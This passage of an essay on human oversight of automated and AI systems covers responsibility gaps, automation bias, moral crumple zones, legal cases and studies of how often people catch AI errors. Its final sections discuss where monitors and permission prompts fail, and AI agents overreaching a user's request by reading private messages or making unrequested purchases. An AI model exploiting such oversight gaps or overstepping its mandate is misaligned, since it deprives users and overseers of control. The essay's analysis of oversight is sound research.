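Safety and responsibility can conflict in self-driving cars. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) consider cars that are clearly better than human drivers in some conditions, where dangerous situations are rare but leave too little time to hand control to a person. Full automation may then be much safer than keeping someone in the loop.

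Suppose a self-driving fleet would have four serious crashes a year. If drivers could override the system, it would have ten, because drivers sometimes take the wheel when they should not. Each of those ten crashes would involve a driver who could have acted differently, while there may be nobody to blame for the four if the engineers and the operating company did careful work. A city that required drivers for the sake of accountability would accept six extra serious crashes a year.

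Baum and colleagues think it may be right to leave the gap open in a case like this. They reject this reasoning for lethal autonomous weapons because they consider the stakes too high. Even for cars, holding the driver accountable may be worth less than it seems, since a driver who had half a second to react is hard to blame.

The city could instead make an official responsible for deciding on which roads and in what weather the cars may run. The official would have weeks to study the evidence, and could meet the tracing condition without making the cars any less safe. If a careless approval led to a crash, the victim could blame the official, even though the official would have made no decision about that particular crash.

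### What makes an overseer both effective and responsible

Many systems do leave a person time to act. For these, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives a more exact account of the power, knowledge, self-control and motivation that an overseer needs:

- *Causal power* must be real. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that colleagues routinely ignore.
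- *Epistemic access*, meaning knowledge of the risk and of which action would reduce it, need not be perfect.
- *Self-control* can fail even in a rested and sober overseer, if the job is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

The four conditions follow from the purpose of oversight, which the paper takes to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it and the person knows about that action, can perform it and wants to. The first three conditions are also the usual conditions of moral responsibility, so the paper sums up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

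Responsibility does not require good intentions, because people can deserve blame for acting badly on purpose. The paper gives the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour. This overseer is useless as a safeguard but fully responsible, because they have power, knowledge and self-control. A well-meaning overseer with a broken stop button is neither effective nor responsible for failing to stop the machine.

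Several people can share responsibility. If the overseer and the organisation's management could both have averted a risk, both are responsible.

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much knowledge or power is enough. The overseer in the earlier example caught 70 of 100 faults, and responsibility for the other 30 depends on why the overseer missed each one. A radiologist who overlooked an obvious bleed while hurrying home could have known about it. If the scan looked just like a healthy one, the radiologist could not have known and should not be blamed.

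Making people answerable can also weaken oversight. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a faulty output through when the reason for rejecting it is hard to explain. Combining roles carries a similar risk, since a manager who must both choose the best candidates and correct unfair rankings may find the two duties conflict.

### Why an overseer may need the system's reasons

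Knowledge is often the hardest condition to meet, because an overseer may see a recommendation without seeing what produced it. Baum and colleagues argue that in many cases this prevents the overseer from being responsible for the decision.

In one hypothetical case, Herbert is a human resources manager whose company uses a system that recommends which job applicants to keep. The system recommends excluding April, a Black woman, because it is biased against Black women. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the system, so Herbert reasonably believes it is fair, and he follows the recommendation.

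Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues compare him to someone who flips a light switch and, because of an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour. That person is responsible for turning on the light but not for the neighbour's injury. Herbert is likewise responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination, so there is a responsibility gap even though the company has a person in the loop.

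An explanation could close this gap. If Herbert could see that April's race and gender had lowered her ranking, he would know that following the recommendation meant discriminating against her. If the explanation instead listed her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and check how the system ranked similar candidates. He might not be certain of discrimination, but he would have grounds to suspect it and could fairly be blamed for ignoring them.

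In another version of the story, Herbert assesses the applicants himself and puts April in his top three, but the system leaves her out of its own. She has relevant experience, excellent grades, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system's ranking may reflect bias or a programming error, or it may reflect a real pattern that Herbert has missed, such as people with this combination of strengths tending to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation, he cannot tell which. Whether he keeps April or drops her, his choice is arbitrary, and he cannot effectively pursue even his own aim of finding the best candidate.

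Baum and colleagues turn this into a dilemma for anyone who wants a human in the loop without explanations from the system. When Herbert and the system agree, its recommendation does not change his decision, so it is of no use to him. When they disagree and his own reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation could improve the decision, but he has no basis for judging whether to follow it, so the system undermines the responsibility he is there to bear.

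Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert can sometimes solve the problem by following whichever of them has been right more often. But they argue that the two records may be equally good, and that a record is hard to establish in hiring. A company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

The concession limits their argument considerably. Hospitals can often find out later whether a patient had a bleed. A radiologist might know from these results that the tool is usually right about a certain kind of scan, and could then responsibly defer to it without knowing why it flagged a particular one. Explanations are most needed where nobody can easily check the outcome, as in hiring.

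Baum and colleagues recommend explanations that give the system's reasons, meaning the information that actually led to its output. This use of "reasons" does not imply that the system is aware of anything. An explanation can leave out minor factors, but it must be faithful, since a plausible story made up afterwards would give Herbert false confidence. Whether existing techniques can produce such explanations is a separate question.

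### Doubts about the gap

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs, doubt that AI creates a responsibility gap. One reason for doubt is that people design, sell, buy and switch on every system, so it seems that at least one of them must be responsible for what it does.

Baum and colleagues reply that this responsibility is indirect and often hard to assign. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the fault might lie with the carmaker, the supplier of a sensor or the company running the car, and each can blame the others. Developers may also have been unable to foresee the harm. For example, they often cannot test a hiring system for bias against gay applicants because their data do not include sexual orientation. Even the least biased system possible may treat a few people unfairly, in which case its developers have done nothing wrong.

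People can be at fault for harm they could not predict in detail, which weakens the point about unforeseeable harm. A dog's owner cannot predict whom the dog will bite, but can still be at fault for letting it off the lead in a playground. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge is not enough, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum does not guarantee that a particular lift will work. But a company that sells a product with a known failure rate has made a decision that it can be asked to defend. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings.

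The gap is therefore probably narrower than Matthias suggests. It covers harm that nobody could have prevented by taking reasonable care, and such harm looks much like an ordinary accident. People already accept that nobody is to blame for some accidents, including the loss of the Mars vehicle in the sandstorm.

Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Neither woman can blame anyone, but they think the cases still differ because people built and used the system that harmed April, and it seems unjust that she has nobody to be angry with. This argument relies on an intuition that readers may not share if everyone involved took proper care.

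Their argument from incentives is stronger. A manager who must answer for a decision has a reason to check it. If only the developer were responsible, companies could use the system carelessly for as long as it stayed on the market.

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Even if nobody deserves blame, someone at the company can still be expected to explain the decision to April, admit that it was wrong and express regret, so the remaining gap is one of blame. Baum and colleagues agree that these steps would go some way towards justice, but they think a victim of discrimination may reasonably want more, including sanctions against the person responsible.

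John Danaher, another philosopher, has argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. The idea is most plausible for tragic choices, in which every option does serious harm to someone. If two patients need the only available ventilator, the doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years despite having done nothing wrong. A machine that made the choice could spare the doctor that guilt.

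But somebody would have to write the machine's rules. If a hospital committee wrote them, it would make the tragic choice in advance, with time to consult patients and defend its reasoning, and it could answer for the rules. Delegation would then move responsibility from the doctor to people better placed to bear it. If nobody had examined the rules, delegation would relieve the doctor but leave the patients worse off.

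Baum and colleagues accept some responsibility gaps but do not welcome them. A biased film recommendation, for instance, does too little harm to justify putting a person in charge of every recommendation. Danaher's argument gives no reason to accept a gap in April's case, because hiring someone else on merit would not have wronged her.

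## The sceptical position: human oversight can give false assurance

The arguments from proper functioning and from responsibility both depend on the overseer being able to do the job. Sceptics think many overseers cannot, and that appointing them anyway does harm. Regulators may approve systems they would otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the overseer may take the blame for other people's decisions.

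### The ironies of automation

These doubts are older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either.

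People find it hard to keep watching a system when little happens. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice. An operator who once ran a plant smoothly may overcorrect after months of monitoring, so that the process swings around its target. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing, and some who controlled plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to find out. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that, and is probably taking over because something unusual has just gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that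 the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in monitoring, which she called "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check them. The operator cannot verify the decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking it.

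Her argument is weaker where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A radiologist, for example, can reject a misplaced kidney outline far faster than they could draw the right one. Her argument is stronger for predictions, because a judge who reads that a defendant has a high risk of reoffending sees nothing that would reveal a mistake.

### What 41 policies ask of people

Governments often use predictions of this kind. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so his criticism applies to real-time oversight and not to audits or regulators.

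Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases at federal agencies. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, as Washington State requires for some government uses of facial recognition.

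Green argues that agencies can easily avoid a ban on solely automated decisions. In high-stakes areas a person usually makes the final decision already, so the ban changes nothing. Elsewhere an agency can get around it by having somebody approve the outputs. Twelve of the laws also let people request human review afterwards, but people can only use this right if they know about it, and the decision may already have harmed them by then.

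Discretion helps only if people override the right outputs. Green cites research on police in London who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. That alone does not prove the judges wrong, since they may weigh factors the tool leaves out. Green also cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, a practice that is harder to defend.

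Some of the evidence Green cites supports human oversight. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Green still concludes from this research, and from experiments on automation bias, that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

None of the documents defines "meaningful" involvement, but they suggest that overseers should understand the system, consider all the relevant information and be free to disagree with the system. Green argues, however, that people often disagree in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong outputs, and that training reduces automation bias without removing it.

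### How required oversight can protect a bad system

Green's second claim is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's errors and defendants' right to a fair process, but in 2016 it allowed judges to use COMPAS, provided they exercised their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

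Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence, and a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. The court could answer that a score may properly be one small influence among others. But even then the score should be accurate, and a judge's discretion does not make COMPAS more accurate.

Oversight can also move blame down the hierarchy. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said facial recognition had not failed. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system on the city's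 residents.

Green adds that some systems would be unjust even if overseers caught every error. Greater accuracy would not satisfy people who object to mass surveillance, for example. Good oversight could even make such a system harder to oppose.

### Requiring proof before adoption

Green wants institutions to prove that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to show that the intended use does not violate fundamental rights. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. Green does not want to ban all the algorithms or leave them unsupervised.

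| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Green is a critic of government algorithms, but thinks that too much human involvement could make the decisions in the top left cell of the proposal worse.

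If people are to work with an algorithm, the agency would need evidence that the combination improves decisions and that people can carry out the planned oversight. Researchers would first run laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would also need to plan how to monitor its staff after adoption, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. Finally, it would publish its case and obtain democratic approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the city council's consent.

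The proposal makes senior officials answer for a decision they control. Its weakness is that an experiment can include only the errors its designers thought of, while the argument from proper functioning rests on faults nobody foresaw. A trial could therefore underrate an overseer who is good at noticing strange results. Still, an agency whose staff missed most familiar errors would have little reason to trust them to catch unfamiliar ones.

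### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which stalled the aircraft. At one point the two junior pilots were pushing their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high and returned when a pilot lowered it, so the correct action set off the alarm.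 The aircraft crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. A typical report mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and was beginning to replace the sensors. Elish thinks the rules encourage this kind of account. US regulations make the pilot responsible for the flight. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if it does that, the failure can only be the pilot's.

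Elish does not think every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault. The public also did not hear about the accidents until almost two years after the first overdose, which gave investigators time to find the cause. An operator is more exposed to blame when a dramatic accident makes the news at once.

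Her article deals with public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Courts have more time and better evidence than reporters, so their decisions are a harder test of the idea.

### The Uber test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

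The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second at that point, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to act. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and started to steer when it was too late.

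*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* (Arizona State Law Journal) questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. But Vasquez did not have to wait for the software. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to counter their complacency among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews to a single driver less than five months before the crash.

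The legal consequences were less evenly spread. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (NHPR, 2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

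Elish's description only partly fits this case. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so she had more control than the pilots of Flight 447 had in practice. The limits of human attention do not fully excuse her either, because the car had been driving itself for just 19 minutes, less than Bainbridge's half hour, and she had been distracted throughout the trip. But the NTSB regarded prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation, which Uber should have expected and guarded against. Several parties contributed to Herzberg's death, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

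### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A civil court can divide responsibility more finely. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

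In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. The damages against Tesla were $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages (*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Claims Journal, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

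Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, with support from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court upholds Tesla's liability, the attorneys general want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. In November 2026, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash and the car had no defect.

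According to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), the victims' side replies that the jury had enough evidence to find the car defective and to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety. More generally, a company that exaggerates what its system can do deprives the overseer of knowledge they need, and then has a weaker claim to blame them for relying on it.

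The jury still placed two-thirds of the fault on the driver, McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road. But it also held Tesla liable, so McGee was not a complete moral crumple zone shielding the company from blame. If the verdict stands, it will show that a manufacturer can owe a large sum even when the person supervising its system was mostly to blame.

### What EU product liability law changes

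People in the EU who are injured by faulty software will soon have a stronger claim against its maker. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market after that date. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product.

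The new Directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud programs, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. It also remains liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from something it still controls, such as an update or a missing security fix.

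Injured people must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The Directive also keeps an older rule that bears on the moral crumple zone, under which a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to someone else's mistake. If a defective head-scan tool and a careless radiologist both miss a bleed, the patient can claim full compensation from the vendor, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. In the Florida case, by contrast, Tesla's share of the fault limited the compensation it owed.

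The Directive does not cover many of the harms that worry sceptics. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. A job applicant rejected by a biased system could not claim under it for the discrimination alone, and a rental firm could not claim for lost business records. A tool that occasionally misses a bleed is not necessarily defective either, because a product only has to be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and they are rarely entitled to expect perfect safety.

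### Software monitors that refer doubtful cases to people

If people are poor at watching for rare faults, a monitoring program could check every output, let the clear cases through and refer the doubtful ones to a person.

Software is fast enough to block a command like the one that deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds, and it can monitor without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Bainbridge thought automatic alarms should detect unlikely faults. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

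A monitor also makes better use of the overseer's time. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and a monitor refers 500 to the overseer, including 80 of the faulty ones. The overseer then has a twentieth as many outputs to review, and 16% of them are faulty instead of 1%. If the extra time for each output lets the overseer catch 90% of the faulty ones they see, they will catch 72 of the 100. They will miss eight, and nobody will review the 20 that the monitor did not refer.

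The result depends on which cases the monitor flags as doubtful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes conformal prediction, a method in which a system gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one in the set, and a person chooses if there are several. On certain tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the set.

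The guarantee can sound stronger than it is. Suppose a tool with a 95% guarantee sorts 10,000 scans into "bleed" and "no bleed", and lists both answers for 2,000 of them. The guarantee allows the right answer to be missing from 500 lists. A list with both answers cannot be wrong, so all 500 mistakes could fall among the 8,000 scans that no person sees, an error rate of more than 6% in the cases the system treated as clear. The guarantee also assumes that new scans resemble those used to set up the method, so it may fail when a hospital buys a different scanner.

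Some dangerous errors produce no sign of uncertainty that would prompt a system to refer the decision to a human. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The EDPS also warns that a system may calculate that its uncertainty is high and still continue, unless its designers have built in a way to hand over the decision.

Like any second checker, a separate monitor adds little if it shares the blind spots of the system it checks. In the example above, a monitor with many of the same weaknesses might refer only 20 of the 100 faulty outputs to the human overseer, so at least 80 would get through however good the overseer was.

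The Tempe crash shows the value of a more independent check. Uber's modified Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched these off while its software was driving, to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a British reconstruction with a crash dummy, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available during self-driving tests.

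### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of oversight can accept much of this evidence and still reject the conclusion. Many of the failures came from badly designed jobs. Uber could have kept two people in each car and checked whether they were watching the road. The EDPS recommends interfaces that make operators think critically. It also wants organisations to treat a system as automated whenever staff rely heavily on its recommendations, even if a person formally makes the decision.

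Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, also place many causes of failed oversight outside the overseer. Only one of their five categories of failure covers human weaknesses such as fatigue. The others cover faults in the machine, the workflow and the interface, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. They also distinguish jobs by how much a person can change. A driver who can only accept or reject a route has less influence than one who chooses among several or works out the route with the software step by step. Closer involvement makes more of the process visible, but they find that it makes responsibility harder to assign.

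Green agrees that design can help, for example when a system asks people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's suggestion. But he doubts that better design will solve the whole problem, because people would still have to check systems that predict better than they do. He disagrees with the defenders partly over the burden of proof. They can point to overseers who succeed under good conditions, but Green wants each agency to show that its own overseers will.

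The human-factors paper *The ironies of human factors* (2025) answers Bainbridge differently. Engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to remove or control. The paper describes it as an asset without which few of the field's usual solutions would work. Operators can prevent accidents by adapting when a procedure does not fit, but accident statistics do not record these successes. This is a reasonable warning against judging people only by their recorded errors, though it does not show that they can stay alert to a system that rarely fails.

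The two sides are closer on blame than they seem. Under the argument from responsibility, people are to blame only if they had the power and knowledge to prevent the harm, so it never justified punishing whoever was nearest. By this standard, Elish's cases are misuses of the argument and do not refute it. Green similarly would not excuse operators completely, but he would judge them less harshly when their employer had no evidence that anyone could do the job.

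Software monitors do not remove the need for people either. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working. A second alarm could monitor the first, but eventually a person has to check whether the alarms still work. Engineers can do this by feeding the monitor known faults and examining some of the cases it did not flag.

Somebody must also decide how doubtful a case has to be before the monitor refers it, weighing missed faults against wasted checks.

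## How often people catch an AI system's mistakes

People sometimes catch an AI system's errors and sometimes miss them, so the case for oversight depends heavily on how often each happens. Researchers measure this in two main ways. Some compare how well a person working with an AI system performs against the person alone and the system alone. Others plant mistakes in the system's output and count how many the person misses.

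### People and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted every difference into Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

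On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). So an organisation that cared only about the measured result would, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two. The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as an overseer does when accepting or rejecting an output.

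People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. This was less accurate than the AI alone, so people introduced more mistakes than they corrected. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

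Bainbridge's argument about monitoring would predict this pattern, which complicates the case for adding a human reviewer to a system that outperforms people. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and these experiments include few disastrous ones.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

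The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and the results varied widely between experiments. Still, two nearly separate bodies of evidence support the same conclusion, so the earlier result was probably not limited to older AI systems.

In a trial with 50 physicians, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a language model did not improve diagnoses by a statistically significant amount (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The model alone scored higher than the physicians did.

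### Wrong advice, planted on purpose

These comparisons mix sound outputs with faulty ones. To study how people respond to faulty outputs, researchers have to know which outputs are faulty, and the easiest way is to introduce the faults deliberately.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

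| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers chose the right category despite a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as the least experienced, but wrong suggestions still led to wrong answers from them more than half the time. Automation bias doesn't explain all of those errors, since the same readers miscategorized nearly a fifth of the mammograms even when the suggestions were correct. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so the radiologists had more reason than usual to be suspicious.

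*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. They were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check independently.

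Language models raise the same problem, but the doctor reads a written argument instead of a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

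The physicians given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These averages cover six cases, and both groups saw the same advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, and all six cases were about equally hard, the physicians given faulty advice reached the right diagnosis in roughly 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

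That is a much better result than the radiologists', but the two are hard to compare. The physicians could consult other resources, and they did not have to look at the AI's answer. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT, so some avoided the errors by never seeing them. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that even doctors with training do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better with none.

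### What people approve when AI agents ask

A coding agent can stop and ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests.

That number alone is a poor measure of vigilance, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

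Anthropic also ran the commands past a classifier, a program that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed if their mistakes had been independent of its mistakes. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were also hard for people to catch.

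Anthropic published the experiment to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. The company reports hit rates without the matching false alarm rates. These limitations do not fully explain a hit rate below 14% for a clearly dangerous command.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of mistake and found that people did much better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the request.

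The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked, on average, 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions. Treating those averages as the hit rate and false alarm rate gives a d' of about 1.8, a little below that of the invented overseer in the earlier example. Some of the misses were arguably reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Without that call, participants blocked about 68% of the overreach.

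Other participants wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on each action one by one. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

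Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Seven of the 18 requests Yan's participants saw were bad, while the testers faced one bad request in a long session. Yan's participants also read a plain description of what each action would do, whereas the testers saw a command.

Commands can be very hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script, which the request does not show. In the paper's study of 290 reports, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

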